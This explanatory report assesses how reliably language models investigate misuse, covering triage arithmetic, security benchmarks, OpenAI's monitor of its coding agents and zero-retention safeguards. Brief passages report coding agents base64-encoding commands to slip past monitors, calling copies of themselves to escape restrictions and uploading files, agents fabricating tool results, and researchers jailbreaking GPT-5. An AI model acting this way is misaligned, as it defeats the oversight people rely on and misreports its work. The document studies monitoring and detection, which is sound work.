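# Reliability of language models as investigators of other models' misuse

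## What does it mean for one model to investigate the misuse of another?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a great deal of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. People use them to write, to program and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number use them to defraud others or break into networks. The companies have to find those people, but their staff can read only a small fraction of the traffic, so other language models do part of the reading.

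Misuse here means using a model in a way that breaks the law or its provider's rules. It also includes harm that an AI agent (a model that can run commands, open files and browse) causes while carrying out a task, whether or not its user wanted the harm. The investigator model is the language model that reads the records and drafts a conclusion about them. The investigated model is the one whose use or behaviour is in question. The two may well be the same product, because a provider's best model is often the obvious choice for reading records of its own activity.

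A wrong accusation can get a company's account closed, lead to someone being reported to the police, or end up in a published report, while a missed case means the attacker can continue.

### One case, from log to action

In an invented example, a five-person software contractor pays for a coding agent. One Monday, somebody on the contractor's account asks about weaknesses in the remote-access program that a hospital supplier uses. Three days later, in a new conversation, somebody asks which actions a security product records. The following week, somebody tells the agent to log in to a server, pack a folder of customer records into an archive and send it to an outside address.

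The provider's systems keep a log of every prompt, every reply, every command the agent issues (a tool call), and everything the computer returns (a tool result).

An automatic detector scores the last session as likely data theft and raises a flag, a signal that a conversation or account may involve misuse. A flag is weak evidence on its own because nearly all accounts are innocent. Suppose the base rate, the share of real misuse among everything examined, is one account in 10,000. If the detector flags every guilty account and one in a hundred innocent ones, it will flag about a hundred innocent accounts for each guilty one. A false positive is an innocent conversation, account or machine that an investigation judges guilty.

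That arithmetic is the reason for triage, which sorts flags into those to dismiss, those to investigate and those that need immediate action. The contractor's flag goes forward for investigation, and the investigator model retrieves the two earlier conversations, the sign-in history and the full list of commands. Because the flag arrived with the label "data theft", the two earlier questions look like preparation for stealing data. If the label had been "security test", they would look like normal work for a contractor whom the supplier had hired to probe its defences. The investigator therefore risks anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first explanation or piece of evidence.

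Next the model drafts its findings, each a single statement of fact. One finding is that the account sent the customer archive to an outside server. The log contains the command to send it, but the tool result two lines later shows that the connection timed out. The records establish only an attempt, so the finding is unsupported. It would still be unsupported if the archive had left by some other route and the statement were true. Evidence binding, a preserved link from each finding to the exact record it refers to, protects against this kind of error. It lets a reader open the command and its result side by side and quickly see the mistake.

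The log doesn't show whether the owner, an employee or a stranger with a stolen password was at the keyboard. The right response is justified abstention, which means declining to say who it was and stating which record is missing.

The case file contains the findings, the evidence for them and the recommended action. In this case, the recommendation is to suspend the account and ask the contractor whether the supplier commissioned a test. A named person approves the recommendation before anyone acts on it, which is called sign-off. If the contractor appeals, someone who had no part in the case will need the audit trail, a record that lets an outsider reconstruct how the provider reached, checked and approved each finding.

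### Three jobs, three kinds of evidence

In the contractor's case, "investigate" could mean any of three jobs, and a model's skill at one is poor evidence of its skill at the others.

The simplest task is classifying a message, which means deciding whether it asks for something the rules forbid. The evidence is the text, perhaps the few exchanges before it, and the rule. This is fairly easy to test because two reviewers with the same text and rule can compare their answers directly.

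Judging an account over many sessions is much more demanding, because each session may be harmless by itself. The evidence lies in the order and timing of the sessions and in links between accounts: which questions came first, whether two accounts share a payment card, whether the sign-ins suddenly moved to another continent. Even an investigator who is right that an account was misused can blame the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for keeping it private. They stole a target's API keys, the credentials that let software call a model, and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who traced the attacks only as far as the key would have blamed its owner, who was a victim of the theft.

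To explain what an autonomous agent did, an investigator has to establish why it did it. The contractor's agent may have tried to send the archive because its user ordered it to, or because it read a web page where an attacker had planted an instruction (prompt injection). Or the user may have asked only for a backup, and the agent chose a reckless way to make one. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's complete instructions, its permissions, and every call and result in sequence. Sometimes the investigator also needs to examine the outside machine, since an agent's statement that it has done something does not prove that it has. In real cases, the causes can be hard to separate. In one espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian state, the operators' agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the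 products no longer detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. It would be a significant error to report that the user rewrote the malware, or to leave the user out of the account.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Both companies publish an outline of their procedure. OpenAI's, described in *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026 version), starts with automated systems: classifiers (small models that sort content into categories), reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI also uses external notices and user reports. Staff then "may review flagged content to determine appropriate actions", so human review is not guaranteed. Actions range from a warning to loss of the account, depending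 on the law, the severity and any earlier violations. Users can appeal, and OpenAI commits to reversing its decision if the appeal succeeds.

That page places a reasoning model at the detection stage. It leaves open whether the model only flags conversations or also collects the history, weighs explanations and writes the text a reviewer relies on. The difference is large, because a reviewer who receives a finished narrative starts from the model's interpretation instead of the evidence in the flagged conversation.

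Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a process that goes further than moderation. The company detects concerning activity through its own tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. It then investigates what the actor was doing and how. Where the evidence allows, it also works out who is behind the activity, a step called attribution. It bans the accounts to disrupt the operation, uses what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shares some of those findings with governments, partners and the public. Keeping attribution separate and conditional is sensible, because an account can deserve a ban long before anyone knows who owns it. The page refers to "our investigators" and doesn't indicate how much a model contributes to their work.

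The company has been more forthcoming about how it ranks cases. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account they started from a summary of the observed activity. They extracted the techniques it described and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which yielded 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, built from three parts:

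- the actor's threat profile,
- the model's contribution to the harm requested, and
- the observed or potential impact.

Guru and colleagues score each case by adding threat, contribution and impact, because they want to identify the cases that most deserve a defender's attention. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Multiplication suits a forecast of whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an ingredient fails, but it can hide cases that a defender should examine. One of their examples is a novice who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself from machine to machine. With made-up values of 0 for threat, 25 for contribution and 20 for impact, multiplying gives 0 and the case would be missed, while adding gives 45 and the case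 would be reviewed.

Because the score is a sum, a high number does not establish guilt. The novice has no bad intent and still scores well above zero. Guru and colleagues say explicitly that the score measures how concerning a case is. That makes it sensible for triage, but an investigator model that treated it as a measure of guilt would produce false positives.

The results also give a reason to distrust simply counting an actor's techniques. The actor with the highest risk score, the maximum of 100, ran the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. It stood out because the attackers had set up an agent to chain the stages of an attack together with little human help. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect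 correlation). To find a dangerous account, an investigator therefore has to understand how the actions connect, which is much harder than listing them.

None of this measures how often an investigation reaches the wrong conclusion. Every account in the study had already lost its access, so the data contain no innocent accounts for comparison. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to map, which excludes those with little detail, where a mistaken ban is presumably most likely. In the method section, they write "we produced a summary" for each account without specifying whether an analyst or a model wrote it, which matters because the later steps draw on those summaries.

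### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

The division of labour is clearer in a system that OpenAI described in March 2026. OpenAI's staff use coding agents in their daily work, and a language model checks those agents for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the user or the company intended. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most powerful model. For each session, it received everything the agent saw, every tool call and the agent's chain of thought, which is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

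The system covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder came from custom or local set-ups. Among other things, it caught agents encoding commands in base64, a simple re-spelling of text, to get past monitors, and agents calling other copies of themselves to escape a restriction. Some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage, scheming (the pursuit of hidden goals) or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

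Coverage of 99.9 per cent means that the monitor read nearly everything. It does not measure what share of incidents the monitor detected. OpenAI did report that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported independently, as well as others, which is reassuring but limited evidence about detection.

Suppose the agents misbehave 100 times, 20 times conspicuously and 80 times subtly. Employees report ten incidents, all conspicuous. The monitor catches all 20 conspicuous incidents and eight of the subtle ones. It has therefore caught all ten reported incidents and 18 that nobody reported, but missed the other 72. Its success rate on reported incidents would be a fair estimate of its overall detection rate only if the incidents people notice were no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest. In practice, employees and the monitor detect the same things, such as a deleted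 folder, an odd message or a failed login. Ten incidents is also a small sample. Even without this overlap, catching all ten would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with missing about a quarter of all incidents.

The absence of observed scheming calls for the same caution, because an agent that schemed well would be among the subtle cases. The investigator and the model it investigated also came from the same company and the same line of models. If the two are similar, they may have shared blind spots, which are errors both make because of that similarity. OpenAI runs several monitors over each session, including some older models, which should help to the extent that the older models differ from the model being investigated. A better test of what gets missed would be to plant known kinds of incidents in the traffic, including subtle ones, and count how many the monitor finds.

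### From single messages to patterns

OpenAI's internal monitor can read whole sessions because the company owns all the data. Monitoring customers' sessions has been harder because many businesses buy access on terms of zero data retention, which means the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the reply after processing a request. Safety checks under those terms examine each interaction as it happens and keep no record of it.

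Judging each conversation separately works badly against a patient attacker. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about the weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Defenders routinely ask both questions too. A detector without memory can either let both through or become strict enough to flag each of them, which would give its reviewers too many innocent security engineers to check. To do better, it has to see the conversations together. Attackers' methods are another reason to connect conversations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent assigned attack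 tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Anthropic first responded with a policy, effective 9 June 2026, that ended zero data retention for many business customers on its most capable models and required 30 days of storage. Banks, hospitals and law firms found this difficult. Both companies then designed systems that link a customer's conversations over time while preventing their own employees from seeing the content.

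OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, where it is encrypted with keys the customer holds. When the systems find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity. OpenAI can still use that signal to decide on enforcement. The customer can investigate with its own records and may choose to share some of them in an appeal.

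According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective that summarises OpenAI's technical guide, the system saves an exchange only when a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it, and the encrypted copy expires after 30 days. An investigator may therefore find an alarming exchange in storage but not the harmless one that explained it.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* followed in September. In Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud account under its own keys. Flags go directly to the customer's staff, who handle them from that point. Pogorelec notes that an alert,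 which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, contains neither prompts nor replies, so whoever receives one has to search the stored logs for records that support it or point to an innocent explanation.

Customers can now use both systems, at least in part. Kovacs (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta. It works with Claude bought from Anthropic or through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's platform to follow. Private Safety Processing began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI's *your data*, a page of its developer documentation, now lists two forms of Private Safety Processing. One keeps storage under the customer's control. The other keeps encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure, which human reviewers may not open unless the law requires it.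 By default, OpenAI still keeps a log for ordinary API customers for up to 30 days.

An investigator that reads longer histories should catch misuse that single messages conceal. It also has more chances to see a pattern that isn't there, because some of the questions a busy programmer asks over a month will look like steps in a plan by coincidence. Neither company has published figures on how often its cross-session alerts are correct.

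That gap affects the evidence on model investigators generally. Providers hold the real misuse cases and rarely release them, and even they may never learn the truth about an account. Researchers have therefore worked mostly on related problems where they can know the answer. Some give a model the records of a security incident and ask what the attacker did. Others use faults that engineers have already traced, or deliberately caused, in large computer systems. Experiments in which one model judges another's conduct are closer to the subject. System faults involve no intent or concealment, so results from them carry over best to the mechanical parts of an investigation, such as reading logs and citing them correctly, and least to judgements about intent.

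## How often do model investigators reach the right verdict?

Computer security is the best-measured stand-in for real misuse cases. Analysts read alerts from automatic detectors, decide which reflect an attack and work out what the attacker did. In tests published by several groups in 2026, models given the right records usually caught most of the real attacks. Their false alarm rates varied much more. GPT-5 raised no false alarms in 80 harmless cases in one test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 80 per cent of the harmless log sections malicious in another.

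### Sorting alerts and reconstructing attacks

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a test with two kinds of task. The first uses 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts. The model receives evidence, such as a recording of network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, runs forensic tools on it and answers a series of questions, 229 in all. For example, it must determine whether the traffic contains signs of port scanning (a search for ways into a machine) and, if so, which address the scan came from.

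Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best of the eleven models. It answered an average of 81.7 per cent of the questions in each incident correctly, but got every question right in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7 per cent and got every question right in five incidents. Their predecessors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, averaged 71.0 per cent and 57.9 per cent.

Each incident has about nine questions, so even a model with a high score per question makes at least one mistake in most incidents. If mistakes were spread at random, a model that is right 82 per cent of the time would answer every question correctly in roughly four incidents out of 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in eight, presumably because its mistakes were clustered. For both leading models, the most common cause of failure was that some questions depended on others. For example, a model that can't extract a malicious file from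 the traffic also gets the questions about that file wrong. Invented evidence was a leading cause only for some of the weaker models. Anyone who finds an error in such a case file should recheck the findings that depend on it.

The second part of SIABench is triage, in which the model gets one alert and the matching network traffic and must classify the alert as real or false. Jajodia and colleagues ran four models on 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the real alerts and cleared all 80 false ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed one real alert but wrongly confirmed seven false ones, and the small GPT-4o-mini wrongly confirmed 34. Some of the material triggered the policy filters of GPT-5's provider, and the researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, to get GPT-5 to finish every case. A customer who investigates with an off-the-shelf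 model could have the same problem.

False alarms were a much bigger problem in AuditBench. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) released it in June in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. The test uses system logs, which record each time a program opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network. The researchers staged some of its 51 scenarios on their own machines and took the rest from a public collection by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Five models judged whether an alert was real. In separate tasks, they looked for signs that an attacker had kept a way back in, moved to other machines or sent data out.

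On the DARPA data, all five models caught all five attacks in the alert task, but they also flagged between 8 and 80 per cent of the harmless log. The scoring inflates the detection result. Because the logs were too long to read at once, the researchers split them into chunks of 400 lines. A model got credit for an attack if it flagged any chunk of that scenario, while every harmless chunk it flagged counted as a false positive. Each attack scenario had between three and seven chunks, so a program that flagged 80 per cent of chunks at random would almost certainly have caught all five attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect detection is therefore very little evidence of skill. GPT-5's is stronger evidence because it flagged only 12 of the 145 harmless chunks.

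Even an 8 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each chunk makes a false alarm likely over a long record. The longest harmless log had 28 chunks, and a model with an independent 8.3 per cent chance of flagging each one would flag at least one 91 per cent of the time. This is a concern for anyone who plans to have a model review months of a customer's history in chunks.

Larger models were not reliably better. On the staged alerts, Llama 4 Maverick caught all five attacks and flagged none of the 21 harmless chunks, while GPT-5 flagged three of the harmless chunks. On the DARPA data, however, Llama flagged twice as many harmless chunks as GPT-5. Changes to the prompt and the log format helped some models and hurt others, so a provider would have to test the exact combination of model, prompt and log format it plans to use.

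In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test than either of these, on an in-house agent at Amazon Web Services. They took 129 patterns from anonymised records of past incidents, recreated the environments in test cloud accounts and replayed either an attack or a harmless look-alike. Variations brought the total to 794 cases. Averaged over ten runs, the agent detected 97.1 per cent of the 475 real threats and cleared 73.4 per cent of the 319 false alarms. According to the company's operational data, experienced human analysts detect 85 to 90 per cent of real threats and clear 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms, although they worked on different cases and under time pressure.

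Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Weighted by the number of cases, the clearance rates for the four types of attack average about 69 per cent, below the headline figure of 73.4 per cent. The paper also reports more cases with at least five new findings (68.4 per cent) than with at least three (64.6 per cent), which is impossible. The clearance rate is best taken as around 70 per cent, and the figures on depth of investigation deserve little weight.

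The agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, where it correctly dismissed only 47.8 per cent of the false alarms. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to missing evidence, since the agent could read the record of commands sent to Amazon's cloud services, but that record leaves out what programs do inside a machine. The test also allowed only two verdicts, real or false alarm, so the agent could not abstain when the decisive record was missing.

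### What the workflow contributes

Scores in these tests depend on the model, the searches it can make and the order in which it makes them. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), a study from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, measured how much the searches and their order matter. The researchers tested four small models. Each test paired an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" with half an hour of logs from one web server. In the bare version, the model saw the alert and some totals, such as the number of events and the busiest addresses, then answered malicious, benign or uncertain. In the full version, the model first chose searches from a short menu and a program ran them. A second call to the same model summarised the results, and a third gave the verdict. Each model ran each version 100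 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period.

The model recognised the attack in none of the 400 runs on the attack logs without the searches, but in 93 per cent of runs with them. The paper's text describes the failures as benign verdicts, but its table shows that about two-thirds of them were "uncertain". That was the correct answer, because the totals alone could not show whether an attack had occurred. The evidence of the attack was 286 failed logins for a single user, in a file that the model could reach only by searching. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an investigator needs the right records, but it does little to show that the workflow improved the model's judgement.

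In 400 runs on the quiet logs, the full workflow gave a benign verdict 56.5 per cent of the time and a malicious verdict twice. The remaining verdicts were uncertain, including all 100 from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini therefore made no false accusations on these logs, but a person would still have to clear every innocent case.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) compared five common ways of organising the same model, GPT-4.1, with the same evidence available to each. The test replays four days of a company's logs through a working security system, and the model has to find its own evidence for each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by an attack. The setups ranged from a quick verdict after a few searches to elaborate schemes of voting and self-checking. All five missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attacks, and the quick verdict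 did best overall.

Many of the misses followed a search that found nothing. The version that searched step by step dismissed 98.6 per cent of attacks when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search found something. The models often treated an empty result as a sign of innocence, although it can also mean that the model searched the wrong hour or misspelled a name.

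Tsegai and colleagues then built a stricter system, AIDA. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of innocence or its search was sufficiently complete. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

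This is a big improvement, but the argument between agents may explain little of it. In a smaller trial with 54 attacks, the first agent alone missed four, as many as the full system. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one. The attacks were also unusually easy to recognise. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 1,247 alerts, and all 220 were attacks. A one-line program that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms, which beats AIDA. A second set of logs is better evidence because it was more varied, though it had only 20 attacks among 337 alerts. AIDA caught 19 of them and wrongly escalated two harmless alerts. The choice of model still mattered a great deal. In the same arrangement, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B caught about one attack in eleven.

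Repeated runs of the same case can also produce different results. Jajodia and colleagues ran two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three times each and found that overall scores changed little, though GPT-4o fluctuated more on the harder tasks, where one wrong command could disrupt every later step. In SIR-Bench, scores varied by 1 to 3 percentage points over ten runs. Even when the average is stable, however, different people could be wrongly accused in each run. The Oslo data are more informative here because they repeat one case 100 times. On identical attack logs, Gemma 3 answered "malicious" 81 times, "uncertain" 15 times and "benign" four times.

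### How many of the accusations are true?

A detection rate of 97.1 per cent does not mean that 97.1 per cent of accusations are correct. That share also depends on the base rate. If *b* is the share of flags that are real, *d* the detection rate and *r* the share of false alarms that the investigator clears, then the share of real cases among those it passes on is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)).

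Suppose an investigator with the SIR-Bench rates receives 10,000 flags, of which 100 are real. It would pass on about 97 of the real cases and 26.6 per cent of the 9,900 false alarms, about 2,633. The figure of 100 is only illustrative, but the invented detector in the contractor's case would give almost the same proportion, one guilty account for every hundred innocent ones.

| Real cases among 10,000 flags (assumed) | Real cases passed on | False alarms passed on | Real share of cases passed on | Real cases dismissed |
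|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 97 | 2,633 | 3.6% | 3 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 971 | 2,394 | 28.9% | 29 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,855 | 1,330 | 78.5% | 145 |

If 1 per cent of accounts are involved in misuse, about 27 of every 28 that the investigator flags are innocent. With the lower clearance rate of 69 per cent, 3.0 per cent of flagged accounts are real cases of misuse. On SIR-Bench, 84 per cent of the agent's accusations were correct, a much higher share because 60 per cent of the cases were real attacks.

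The same investigator could still be very useful for triage. In the first row, it removes almost three-quarters of the flags and misses only three real cases. But closing accounts on its verdicts alone would be indefensible, because at that base rate it would have to clear 99 per cent of the false alarms for even half of its misuse verdicts to be correct.

The better results elsewhere still don't show that an investigator is safe to rely on when real cases are rare. AIDA wrongly escalated 1.2 per cent of harmless alerts in its main test. If 1 per cent of alerts were real, more than half of its accusations would be false. GPT-5 cleared all 80 false alarms in SIABench, but a model that wrongly escalates 3.7 per cent of harmless alerts would have a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. With the same share of real alerts, about four in five of that model's accusations would be false. A test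 would need thousands of innocent cases to show that an investigator is reliable enough, and none of these tests has more than about a thousand.

### Finding the culprit and sparing the innocent

An investigator can identify the attacker correctly and still harm bystanders. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) built a simulation to separate correct identification from harm to bystanders. A defending model reads logs, alerts and emails while a simulated attacker moves from a deceptive email towards stealing data. The defender has 15 steps, in which it can isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's password. Barnes scores the model's actions and ignores its written report. Every episode contains a real attack, so a wrong action affects an innocent machine or user while that attack is under way.

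Barnes's results page, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), reports that all four models in the original comparison identified the real threat whenever they acted. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also took at least one wrong containment action in 45 per cent of the 40 episodes, Gemini 3 Flash in 57.5 per cent, DeepSeek v3.2 in 65 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 82.5 per cent. A version of the paper dated 3 February gives higher figures for the same comparison, from 72 to 97 per cent. The two versions also describe evaluation sets of different sizes, so the test may have changed. Sonnet 4.5 was the most restrained model in both.

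The most useful measure for a misuse investigation is how often the model checked the evidence before acting. Barnes measures the share of containment actions that the model took after fetching trusted evidence about the specific target. Isolating the right machine doesn't count if the model hadn't read any log that mentions that machine. The four models met this standard for 37.5 to 54.2 per cent of their actions. GPT-5.2, the lowest of the four, typically acted at the fourth step and kept blocking harmless billing and personnel sites. Barnes attributes this to habits learned in training about what attackers usually go after.

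Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, more often gathered evidence before acting but took wrong actions in more episodes. They had evidence for 72.2 and 62.6 per cent of their actions respectively, and took at least one wrong action in 92.5 and 97.5 per cent of episodes. This is partly because both acted in every episode, and a model that takes more actions has more chances to make a mistake. Sonnet 4.6 took 39 wrong actions for every 100 right ones, slightly fewer than the 44 of the apparently more careful Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 was less discriminating, with 79. Sonnet 4.5 took no action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all 15.

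With 40 episodes per model, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 60 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and from 68 to 91 per cent for GPT-5.2. So the gap between those two is real, but the order of the models in between is uncertain. Barnes's scoring doesn't penalise inaction, so the overall score can't show which balance between haste and caution is best. There are also no human results for comparison. The models ran under different conditions too. According to the project's leaderboard, *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering by default, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without that step. A provider would presumably turn reasoning on for an investigation, which might improve the two Claude models' results.

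### From security alerts to AI misuse

Mechanical skills, such as following a file or a stolen password through long logs, should carry over well. Models improved quickly at this work between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and most of the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones should do better.

Investigating an account takes more initiative than judging a single alert, because the sessions that explain a flagged session may not have triggered a detector themselves. Models seem weaker at taking that initiative. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten simulated break-ins. The models reliably found problems that an alert had pointed out, but struggled to look for others and to repair the damage completely.

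The larger difference is that these tests mostly avoid questions of intent. Begimher and colleagues designed their harmless cases so that a proper investigation would find clear evidence of innocence. An investigation of the contractor's case might find none. Whether the hospital supplier ordered a security test depends on a contract or an email, and the provider's log contains neither. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events in ordinary security work also stay ambiguous until the investigator learns people's roles and what maintenance the company had approved. Three of their 225 attack alerts were identical to a harmless log entry except for the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three.

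Harmless requests that look just like malicious ones are probably much more common in AI misuse investigations, since security engineers and attackers ask many of the same questions. The logs have one advantage over system records because users often explain in plain language what they want. But an attacker can claim to have permission for a test in exactly the same words as someone who has it.

A provider also often doesn't know the correct verdict in a real case. Even experts disagree on some cases. The engineers who labelled SIR-Bench agreed on the verdict 94.2 per cent of the time, although the incidents were staged and only two verdicts were possible. Appeals reveal some wrongful bans, but only when the user appeals and can make a convincing case, and offenders whom the investigator missed have no reason to come forward. A provider could learn more by having people fully investigate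 a random sample of flags, including those the model dismissed. That would let it estimate its own base rate and the rates of both kinds of error, though nobody could resolve some of the cases.

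## Do they report evidence that is not there?

An investigator model can reach the right verdict and still fill the case file with things the records don't show. Most tests of verdicts would miss this, because they compare the model's answer with the truth and give full marks for a lucky guess. People use the word "hallucination" for at least four different faults, and the contractor's case could contain all of them:

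- The model cites a record that does not exist, such as a sign-in from abroad at 03:14 that appears nowhere in the sign-in history.
- The model reports the result of a check it never made. It writes that the outside server has no history of abuse, but it never looked the server up.
- The model cites a real record that does not say what the model claims. It cites the command to send the customer archive as proof that the archive left, although the transfer failed.
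- The model guesses correctly and presents the guess as established. It writes that the owner typed the command, which happens to be true, although the log shows only that somebody used the owner's password.

A program can detect an invented record by searching for it. It can also detect when an investigator claims a check it never made, by going through the investigator's tool calls. But someone has to read a real record to notice that it is too weak to support the investigator's claim. A correct guess is the hardest to detect, because comparing it with the truth won't show that it was a guess.

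### Invented records and checks nobody made

Jajodia and colleagues tested eleven models on SIABench, their set of 229 questions about security incidents, and ranked each model's main causes of failure. Hallucination, which they define as making up an answer or a simulated result without evidence, ranked third for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and o3-mini. It was not among the main causes for the other eight models, which include GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

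They did not publish a count of made-up answers for any model. The closest figure is the share of questions on which a model gave a confident wrong answer: 11.5 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 14.9 per cent for GPT-5, 40.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B and 58.1 per cent for o3-mini. Llama 3.1 8B had only 23.1 per cent, but it usually ran out of turns before it answered. These figures include answers that were wrong for other reasons, such as a shallow search, so they overstate fabrication, but they also leave out any invented answer that happened to be right.

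Elastic, a security software company, tests which language models work well in its software. It plants a simulated break-in on a live system and gives each model 21 requests. One request is to look up a suspicious file on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. The planted file has the digital fingerprint of a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design, so the right answer is always the same. Some models give a verdict without making the lookup. Elastic can tell because it records every tool call, and it lists fabricated verdicts among the failures its tests consistently find.

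Elastic publishes scores from 1 to 10 for each kind of task. These scores combine fabricated checks with every other weakness, so they don't show how often models fabricate checks. The scoring is also rather lenient, because a plausible answer without the necessary tool call can earn up to 6 points, and Elastic advises against a model only if it scores 5 or below. In principle, a model that skipped every check could still score above 5 if its guesses were plausible.

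*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted how often agents reported a tool's result without having run any tool, though in everyday tasks and mostly with older models. Thirteen models used simulated tools to answer questions about weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Depending on the model, this happened in 0 to 42.5 per cent of runs. GPT-4o never did it in 50 runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did it in 38.5 per cent of 200. The counting rule was conservative and missed between a quarter and a third of the cases that another language model flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

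The software around the models causes much of the problem. The nine commercial models produced 469 runs without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model wrote a request for the tool and a final answer in a single response. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. A different interface raised the share of runs in which Qwen2.5 14B called tools from 61 to 93.5 per cent. A provider can presumably prevent many of these fabrications by making its software wait for the tool's result.

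The fabricated answers that remain can be convincing. Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's runs by comparing each answer with a description of the task, and by majority vote they accepted eight answers from agents that had run no tool. They had no correct tool results to check the answers against. A reviewer who reads only a finished case file is in much the same position.

### Real records that prove too little

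A real record may not support the claim a model cites it for, even though the citation makes the claim look more trustworthy. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms, each raised by at least four of their five models about the same harmless activity. The log entries behind these alarms were real, but in 18 of the 19, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's "most damning evidence" was a task named clear_logs. In the same case, GPT-5 cited a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat and inferred from the name that it deleted security archives. A file's name is weak evidence of what the file does. Four of the 19 alarms were harder to judge because they involved actions that a security team might want to know about, such as switching off a system's integrity checks.

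The same models explained real attacks much better. Anand and colleagues had another model score the explanations of correctly identified attacks against a description of what the attackers had done. The average score was between 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5, depending on the task, and two human raters who checked 30 of the explanations gave broadly similar scores. So an explanation seems fairly trustworthy if the accusation is right, but a wrongly accused customer's case file will contain an equally fluent explanation based on suspicious names.

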